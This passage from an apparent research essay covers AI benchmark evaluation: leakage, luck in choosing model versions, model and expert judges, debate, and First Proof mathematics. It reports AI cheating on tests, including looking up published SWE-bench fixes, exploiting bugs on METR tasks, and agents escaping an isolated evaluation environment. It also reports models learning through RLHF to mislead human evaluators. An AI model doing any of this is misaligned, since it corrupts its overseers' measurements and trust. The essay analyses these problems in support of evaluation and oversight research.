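"Leakage" covers several problems, and measures that stop one often do nothing about another. The most obvious is an exact copy of the test in the training data. A paraphrase can raise a model's score just as much and is harder for developers to filter out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level.

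A private test set prevents both as long as it stays private, but the material it was built from may be public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports can reproduce a memorized diagnosis even if the question was not in its training data. SWE-bench has this problem even with newly written descriptions, because the fixes are part of the projects' public code.

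Training on similar tasks is harder to classify. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples from 37 other Python projects so that developers could train models to repair software without using the test items. This training can make a model better at repairing software, but it could also teach the model how Python maintainers tend to name their functions, which would help it pass overly specific tests without making it a better programmer. Angulo and colleagues count such training as leakage only when it lets a model skip the reasoning the test is meant to measure. They give the example of models that do well on new mathematics word problems but often fail when the names and numbers change.

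A model with tools can also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination in web search results. The results may mention only the benchmark's name, include the article behind a question, or contain the question and its answer. A new test that no model has trained on is still vulnerable if its answers are online.

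In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works for the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro. A second AI system read the records of all 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Jain then blocked access to the published fixes and repeated the tests, both on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version covering more programming languages.

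| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

A model that looks up an answer might still have been able to find it alone. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on Pro (63% of 87.1), but restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points. If all the lost points came from tasks where it had retrieved the fix, the model could still solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself. Its restricted score of 73.0% is just below the 75–77% that an honest, perfect programmer might get given the faulty tests, so Pro may be nearly saturated for this model.

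Cursor sells its own models and promotes its own private benchmark, so its audit warrants caution. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on Pro. The restriction may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, which would exaggerate the effect. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the future fixes from the files models receive, though Jain found that models got most of their answers from the web.

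Agents have also interfered with the evaluations themselves. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them.

### How much a leak adds

The effect of leaked answers is simple to calculate if the model always gets leaked items right and the leaked items are no harder or easier than the rest. Let *L* be the share of items that leaked and *a* the model's true accuracy. Then

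score = *L* + (1 − *L*)*a*

If 20% of the items leaked and a model with a true accuracy of 60% answers all of those correctly, its score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%, eight points above its true accuracy.

A leaked answer helps only on items that the model would otherwise have failed, so the gain is *L*(1 − *a*), where *L* is the share of items leaked and *a* is the model's accuracy without the leak. If 20% of the items leak, a model that is right 90% of the time gains only two points. Leakage can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one even if both have seen the same items. If only one has seen them, their ranking can change. A model with 60% accuracy that has seen half the test scores 80%, ahead of a model with 75% accuracy that has seen none of it.

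Anyone who knows *L* can calculate the true accuracy as (score − *L*)/(1 − *L*). For the first example, that is 0.48/0.80, or 60%. Outsiders almost never know *L*. If they know only that it is between zero and 20%, a score of 68% means the true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 68%.

The assumption about difficulty fails on SWE-bench. A programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will rarely pass a task whose tests require an unstated function name, but a model that remembers the fix can. Leaked answers raise scores the most on faulty tasks like these. If the model could never have passed any of the leaked tasks otherwise, leaking 20% of the tasks would add 20 percentage points to its score.

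### Picking the luckiest version

Scores can also rise without any leak. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests each on 500 items, and reports the best result. Each score varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about two percentage points. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The reported score will therefore be about 1.87 × 2.05 = 3.8 points too high, or 73.8%, although no version is better than any other.

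The gain depends heavily on the size of the test. FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4 appears to have only 41 private problems. On a test that small, choosing the best of 20 versions would add about 13 points. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs to see the scores. The same thing can happen when companies try several private versions of a model on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer.

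Versions of the same model tend to fail the same items, which reduces the expected gain from luck. If half of the variance in their scores is shared, the gain falls from 3.8 points to 2.7. The gain also grows slowly with the number of versions tested. Testing 1,000 independent versions instead of 20 on the 500 items would raise it only from 3.8 points to 6.6.

Testing the chosen version on new items removes the bias, because luck on the old items doesn't carry over to new ones. The developer must then report the new score even if it is disappointing, since testing other versions until one does well would bring the bias back.

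### Looking for leaks

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This finds exact copies but often misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models. Angulo and colleagues argue that the honest entry for those models in a report on leakage is often "unknown".

Outsiders can instead question a model about what it remembers, as OpenAI did. A positive result is convincing because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact line numbers of a change, but it doesn't show how many items leaked, which the formula requires. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 could see the original fix while asking the questions and might have given it away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a model may be able to use something it has read without being able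 to recite it.

When OpenAI used this method on SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases of leakage than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The copyleft licences may have helped, but they don't stop a model from looking up the fix during the test.

Some test writers add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to every file of a benchmark. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string. It also came too late for SWE-bench, because the fixes were already public before anyone made them into a benchmark.

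Researchers can check for leaked answers without seeing a model's training data by comparing its scores on items from before and after that data ends. But the newer items may be harder. Researchers can also change details that shouldn't affect the difficulty, such as names and numbers, and see whether the score falls. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting both results with their margins of error. They regard a fall larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on familiar patterns.

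None of these methods detects answers that a model finds during the test. Detecting those requires reading the record of what the model did, as Jain's auditing system did, and checking each run separately. A benchmark's publishers can't guarantee that it is free of this problem, because the problem depends on the model and on what the tester lets the model access.

Few developers report enough to settle these questions. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 model releases and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed every type of leakage in their classification. The two often disagreed on how to classify the documents, so the rates are rough. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, propose a much simpler rule in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*.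 They say people should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

### Reused tests that held up

Thousands of researchers used the same ImageNet test photographs for years and chose whichever methods scored best, which should have produced a lot of overfitting. In 2019 another team tested existing models on newly collected photographs. Sculley and colleagues write that the models' ranking stayed remarkably consistent, and that they were "deeply surprised" by this.

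Kaggle's competitions gave a similar result. Teams can submit many attempts and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate private test set decides the winner. Even with thousands of teams competing, the public ranking predicted the private one very well. This is partly because the gain from picking the best of many attempts grows slowly as the number of attempts increases.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores were accurate, since overfitting could raise every model's score by a similar amount. These results also provide little evidence about leakage, because the classic image models were trained on a fixed set that researchers had separated from the test set. But every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tried had learned details of standard Kaggle test sets.

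Remaking language model tests with new questions has given mixed results. GSM1k, a 2024 set of new school mathematics problems, imitates the older benchmark GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had overfit to the old ones, but the strongest models did about equally well on both.

More recent evidence also varies from model to model. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, OpenAI's models did no worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. In Jain's tests, blocking access to the fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point on either benchmark, but lowered the newer Opus 4.8's score by 14 points on Pro. A correction for leaked answers that is fair for one model can be badly wrong for its successor. Deng and colleagues' 858 held-back tasks would make it possible to check directly for overfitting, since they resemble the public ones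 but come from different projects.

### When cheating decides the result

METR, a non-profit, tries to measure AI systems' ability as a length of time. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long those people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

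METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
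| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model.

No choice in the table is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is fair only if the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it may remove mostly the tasks the model found hardest. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even its usual rule might give a different result if the wording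 changed.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI provided. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

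## Open-ended work judged by people and by models

A doctor's advice to a worried parent can be good in many ways, and no program can test it the way it can test a software fix. Someone has to judge the answer, so open-ended work like this gives the strongest support to the claim that evaluators must be as capable as the model they evaluate.

In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares an evaluator who knows less than the model to a student marking the teacher's solution. Anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but to find the mistakes in a fluent one, the evaluator may have to read the book. Experienced practitioners have helped test models on medical advice and professional documents, so these tests show how well skilled evaluators can judge open-ended work.

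### Medical advice and doctors' criteria

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. The 262 physicians who helped build it wrote criteria for marking the reply to each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. If someone describes crushing chest pain, for example, a reply might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and lose 8 for suggesting an antacid first. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is

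points earned / total of all positive points

A reply that earns 12 of 20 available points but loses 4 for a mistake therefore scores 8/20, or 40%.

The criteria split one difficult judgment into many easy ones. A model judge doesn't need to know much medicine to confirm that a reply mentions an ambulance, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But the criteria still depend on the physicians' medical judgment. A reply earns nothing for sound advice that no physician thought of, and it loses points for sound advice that the physicians mistakenly thought harmful.

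OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best replies they could. Physicians who worked without AI scored lower than the models. Others improved replies written by OpenAI's September 2024 models, but physicians' edits to replies from the April 2025 models did not raise the score.

Physicians' criteria can still reveal gaps in these models' replies, even when physicians can't improve the replies under ordinary conditions, because recognising what a good reply should contain is easier than writing one that contains all of it. The result also depends on the criteria, since an edit that made a reply clearer or kinder in a way no criterion mentioned would not have raised the score.

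Current models still score well below the maximum on HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI adjusted these scores for length, which is sensible because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. It is hard to tell how much of the top model's missing 37% is real room for improvement without knowing how many points a panel of excellent physicians would earn.

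### Professional documents and expert graders

Criteria work less well when quality depends on how a whole document fits together. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead had experts compare complete pieces of work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks call for outputs such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing, and take an expert about seven hours on average.

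A grader from the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Models did best on tasks that take people under two hours. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed background from the instructions and left it to work out what was needed. Many real assignments are more like these pared-down versions.

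The graders partly rewarded presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points when it was told to check its formatting before submitting and given other advice on layout and length. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

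Two experts who graded the same pair of documents agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Choosing winners by coin toss would give 50%. When other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its document better than the professional's in 23% of their ratings.

Disagreement on that scale limits what the win rate can show. Suppose one document in every pair really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently identifies the better one with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

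*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which equals 0.708 when *p* is about 0.82. A model whose documents were better every single time would still win only 82% of the comparisons. In practice the limit would probably be higher, because experts should agree more often once one document is much better than the other. But some of their disagreement may be a matter of taste, in which case there is no correct verdict to find.

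Random mistakes like these largely average out because each model's win rate is based on 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of the 220 tasks. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most experts share.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval has no upper limit, because a strong model's work could replace the professional's as the standard to beat. The scale could then keep rising, as it does in chess, but only while experts can still tell which document is better.

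GDPval's later results are hard to compare. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard gives one figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, so a comparison between models has to use the same figure for both. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the published tasks but converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings. In June 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1890, and GPT-5.5 second. These ratings rank the models but don't show whether either beats a professional. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

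Expert grading is also slow. At an hour each, 1,980 comparisons take roughly a working year of expert time for every model. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of executive decisions on which leading models fell short of experts. The paper predicts that adding newer models will become steadily less feasible as the experts who graded the first ones become unavailable, and a new panel would give different numbers.

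### Replacing experts with model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed having a language model judge answers to open-ended questions, because human ratings were expensive and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, were ineffective. The judge either compares two answers or gives one answer a score. Comparisons pick up smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being judged.

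Early results from model judges were encouraging. Huyen reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. But she also describes biases in judges of that generation. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude v1 gave its own 25%. Many judges preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4 and Claude also preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words.

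Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the verdicts deals with position bias. A model's preference for its own work is more persistent. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5, and it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, not far below the experts' 70.8% agreement with one another. Agreement was lower on documents by OpenAI's own stronger models and highest on those by weak models, which are easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for the comparisons that matter most, and OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for experts. In 2026, *EuroExec* tried one leading model as a judge and found the biases that earlier research had described.

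Model judgments can also end up in the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 folders of code, but experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. A judge that agrees with most of these labels has therefore mostly agreed with another model from the same family. The paper is unusually open about this, whereas readers of other evaluations may have no way of knowing where the labels came from.

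### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A second model, also right 90% of the time, judges it by answering the same questions and marking the first model correct when the two answers match. The score depends on how the two models' mistakes overlap.

| Where the model and the judge are wrong | Score |
|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 80% |
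| Independently, with different wrong answers | 81% |
| Always on the same questions, with different wrong answers | 90% |
| Always on the same questions, with the same wrong answers | 100% |

The true accuracy is 90% in every row. If the model and the judge are both wrong on a share *e* of the questions, and give the same wrong answer on a share *f* of those, the score is 0.8 + *e*(1 + *f*). A model similar to the judge tends to have a high *e* and *f*, and so a high score.

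If errors are independent, an imperfect judge can still rank models correctly, as an imperfect answer key can. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking can otherwise be completely reversed. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions, and two models are right wherever the judge is right. Model A also gets 5 of the remaining 20 percentage points right, so its true accuracy is 85%. Model B gets 15 of them right, so its true accuracy is 95%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a model's correct answers as wrong and its wrong answers as correct, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%.

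Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but better classifiers often get right nearly everything that worse ones do. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, 79% of which are correct, to score the ten best models. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

High agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. If a judge's verdicts match the truth a share *r* of the time, its score for a model can be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Two models are then certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. If nothing else is known about the judge's errors, agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the correct ranking of two models that are two points apart.

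A judge of open-ended work usually reads the answer instead of writing its own, so its errors come in two kinds. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *p* the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and *q* the share of bad answers that it rejects. Then

score = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* and *q* are the same for every model and the judge is better than chance, the judge's scores rank the models correctly. The ranking may be wrong if one model's mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good answers. Model A is right 80% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of its bad answers, so it scores 78%. Model B is right 75% of the time, but its mistakes sound plausible and the judge catches only half of them, so it scores 84%.

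An evaluator who knows *p* and *q* can undo the damage:

*a* = (score − (1 − *q*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimates and can let them vary between parts of a test. According to the paper, most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. However, someone has to grade some of a new model's answers correctly to learn the rates for that model.

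### What a few true labels can buy

An evaluator can use a few trustworthy verdicts to correct a score based on many cheap ones. Suppose a judge passes 84% of a model's 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers chosen at random, the judge passes 86% and experts pass 80%. The judge seems to be six points too generous, so the corrected score is 78%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right score on average however biased the judge is. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 expert grades.

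Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert labels a judge can save. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without the judge. They then prove that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, *ρ*² can't exceed one half. Each expert label is then worth at most two. If an evaluator would have needed 1,000 expert labels, the judge can't reduce that below 500.

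An example shows where the one half comes from. A model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the judge's verdict is wrong on 100. The judge helps most if it catches all 100 of the model's failures and its only mistakes are rejecting 100 good answers. Half of its 200 rejections are then false alarms, *ρ*² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and rejects 50 good answers, *ρ*² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25. When the judge and the model make equally many mistakes, a label can be worth at most twice the model's accuracy, which approaches two as the model approaches perfection.

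In practice the savings were smaller. With strong judges on MMLU and MT-Bench, each label was worth less than two labels used alone, and often much less, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Earlier work on the same kind of correction rarely gained more than 50%.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the evaluator wants an estimate that is correct on average without assuming anything about how the judge behaves on particular kinds of question. Choosing the sample more cleverly can help, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests it seldom helped by more than a factor of two. Letting the judge give probabilities also helps somewhat, but the same limit holds for prediction-powered inference if the judge's probabilities are no more informative than the model is accurate.

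The theorem's most important assumption is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. When checking an answer is much easier than producing one, the limit on how many expert labels a judge can save is higher. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 20. The theorem therefore matters little for tests of code or formal proofs.

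The theorem doesn't apply to GDPval because GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, more often than the best model won or tied. But if wins and losses are about equally common and there are few ties, 65.7% agreement means a correlation of only about 0.31 between the grader's judgments and the experts'. The grader would then reduce the number of expert comparisons needed by only about a tenth.

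The theorem also applies to people, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can save no more expert labels than a weak model judge can. All these calculations assume that somebody can supply the true labels. If the experts make the same mistakes as the judge, the correction will leave the wrong score in place. Dorner and colleagues show that a weak judge can't replace most of the experts, but they don't show that experts are unable to judge.

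### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has its visitors, rather than experts, judge answers. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The questions are always new, and the ratings, like those in chess, don't require an answer key. But they measure which answers visitors prefer on the questions they happen to ask. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, and may vote for the reply that looks more thorough.

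In August 2024 the site's operators began to estimate how much the appearance of answers affected the ratings. They added length, headings, lists and bold text to the statistical model behind the ratings, and calculated what each rating would be if the answers looked alike. GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction can't be exact, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for good reason. It also leaves out qualities that are harder to count, such as flattery and a confident tone.

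*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, accused LMArena of favouring large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and could choose which result to make public. LMArena replied that the study contained errors, that any developer could test models privately, and that some submitted more models than others. It also argued that picking the version people like best is a real improvement, not a statistical trick.

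The arithmetic partly supports LMArena. If 27 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes against equal opponents, luck would put the highest-rated one about 13 Elo points too high, which is less than two percentage points in expected score. That could change the order of two closely ranked models, but it couldn't move a mediocre model near the top.

Choosing a version that voters really do prefer has a larger effect. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The public version later ranked around thirtieth. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they were weak evidence about the model that people could download.

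### Wrong answers that persuade

Training models to win approval may also train them to hide mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading questions and programming tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. The people in the experiment had only a few minutes to check each answer.

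After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. Although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, they had learned to cite convincing but irrelevant evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

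This training lowers the share of bad answers that the judge catches (*q* in the formula for a judge's score), specifically for the trained model. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. But the experiment shows that a model can mislead its evaluators without being superhuman, as long as it is better at producing plausible answers than they are at checking them in the time they have.

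### Helping the judge

Several methods are meant to make judging easier than answering, and written criteria like HealthBench's are the most developed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers judges that carry out explicit checks instead of just reading an answer and giving a verdict. Such a judge could, for instance, recalculate a financial model's totals. That helps with the parts of a document that have a definite answer, but recalculation can't show whether the plan behind the numbers is wise.

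A model can also point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. For naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred its critiques to people's in 63% of cases. The model sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters argued about a story that they could quote from but the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

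The experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge, not more ability, and these advantages may not be equivalent. A judge can use a verified quotation to establish what happened in a story, but not whether a treatment plan is the best available. A broader study from Google DeepMind in the same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When all the models had the same information, as on mathematics questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

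Researchers can test all these methods by giving non-experts a problem and an AI assistant, then comparing the result with experts' answers to see whether the method worked. The non-experts stand in for future people who can't check their models' work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports a simple version of this test, in which people discussed exam and reading questions with an unreliable chatbot. They did better than both the chatbot alone and people working without it.

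These results are encouraging, but they come from models far weaker than today's, and a more capable assistant is more helpful but also better at misleading people. The tests also work only where experts still know more than the model. Once models are superhuman at a task, researchers will have to assume that a method that worked for non-experts will also work for experts.

### Doing without human labels

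Another approach is to look for the right answers in what the model already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had models label their own training data. Their algorithm starts with a few labels and changes them step by step, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It maximises the sum of

log P(label of item *i* | item *i* and all the other labelled items)

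while also penalising contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. If the model has a clear concept of truth, labelling every item by truth should give it a very predictable set.

On school mathematics, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of replies, Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the datasets' own labels, and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of a person's preference for poems about the sun, which searching for predictable labels would not uncover.

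Truth may not be the most prominent concept either. In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS. Some methods used a model's own answers as examples for further answers. Others searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, for instance by requiring a claim and its denial to receive opposite scores. A third group trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and relied on the result carrying over to harder ones.

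The researchers first tested the methods on data with a feature more noticeable than truth. The instructions were to judge whether each political claim was true, but most methods sorted the claims by political leaning. Their results were consistent, so someone without the answers could think they had succeeded. The methods also became less accurate when the researchers added irrelevant differences in tense or punctuation to mathematics solutions.

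Canavan and colleagues then tested unbalanced training data, because the behaviour that evaluators most want to detect may be rare in real use, and the methods might have almost no examples of it. They used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and varied the share of safe ones from 50% to 100%. Methods without labels did poorly even with equal numbers of each, partly because they relied on features such as length. They often did worse when malicious examples were scarce or absent.

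The last test mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values, but many were at least as confident about the values as about the mathematics. One method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several detectors, and pairing training on easy questions with the search for consistency. Both sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three tests. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems, and some of the datasets were artificial. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, including Wen and colleagues' algorithm, but they did test a procedure that needs less computation and that earlier work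 had found to produce similarly accurate labels.

These methods might work better with a stronger model, which might have a clearer concept of truth. But evaluators would need them most for tasks where nobody has the answers, such as detecting whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If a method had found the wrong concept, it could keep producing confident, consistent labels until something went badly wrong. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing such methods on tasks that have known answers but share the difficulties of the real ones.

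## Unsolved mathematics, where no answer key can exist

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so it can't be in an answer key. A benchmark that relies on an answer key can therefore test whether a model rediscovers what people already know, but not whether it can discover something new.

People can test a model for something nobody knows by giving it an open conjecture, provided they can verify the proof it returns. *Measuring ASI*, a 12 Grams of Carbon blog post, argues instead that people can only ever test a superintelligent system for things they already know. It proposes that such a system should set a test for people, with questions no expert can answer and answers that people can verify once they see them. One suggested example is a proof of an open conjecture, but anyone who can verify that proof could also have given the conjecture to a model and marked its answer.

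The claim is therefore right that an answer key can't exist until the problem is solved, but it leaves open whether anyone can grade a solution once there is one. Mathematics is a favourable case because checking can start as soon as there is a proof, while many discoveries in other sciences need an experiment first.

### Problems with secret answers

A problem that somebody has solved but kept private is the closest thing to an open problem with an answer key. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten such questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question came up in one author's research and had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, the intermediate steps in a larger work. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk.

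The authors posted the answers in encrypted form on the project's website, so that they could later show they had had them all along, and released them about a week later. Because the questions were public, each could serve as a test only once. New ones are scarce, since a typical mathematician might come up with and answer a few a year.

FrontierMath's problems have numerical answers that a program can check against a key. First Proof asks for proofs, and knowing that a theorem is true isn't enough to tell whether a particular proof is correct. Its organisers set no grading scheme for the first round and said it was not yet a benchmark.

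The results were hard to interpret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. OpenAI ran an unreleased model for a week and announced that at least five of its proofs, later six, had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

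OpenAI also said it had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules. The organisers enforced no rules and graded nothing in that round, so there was no official score to correct.

### Thirty referees for 39 answers

The second round, in June 2026, was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Before a problem was accepted, its author tried it on several leading models through a service that kept no data, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. An expert also refereed each human proof.

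The organisers then ran every test themselves. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and two or three read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the correction. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

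| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
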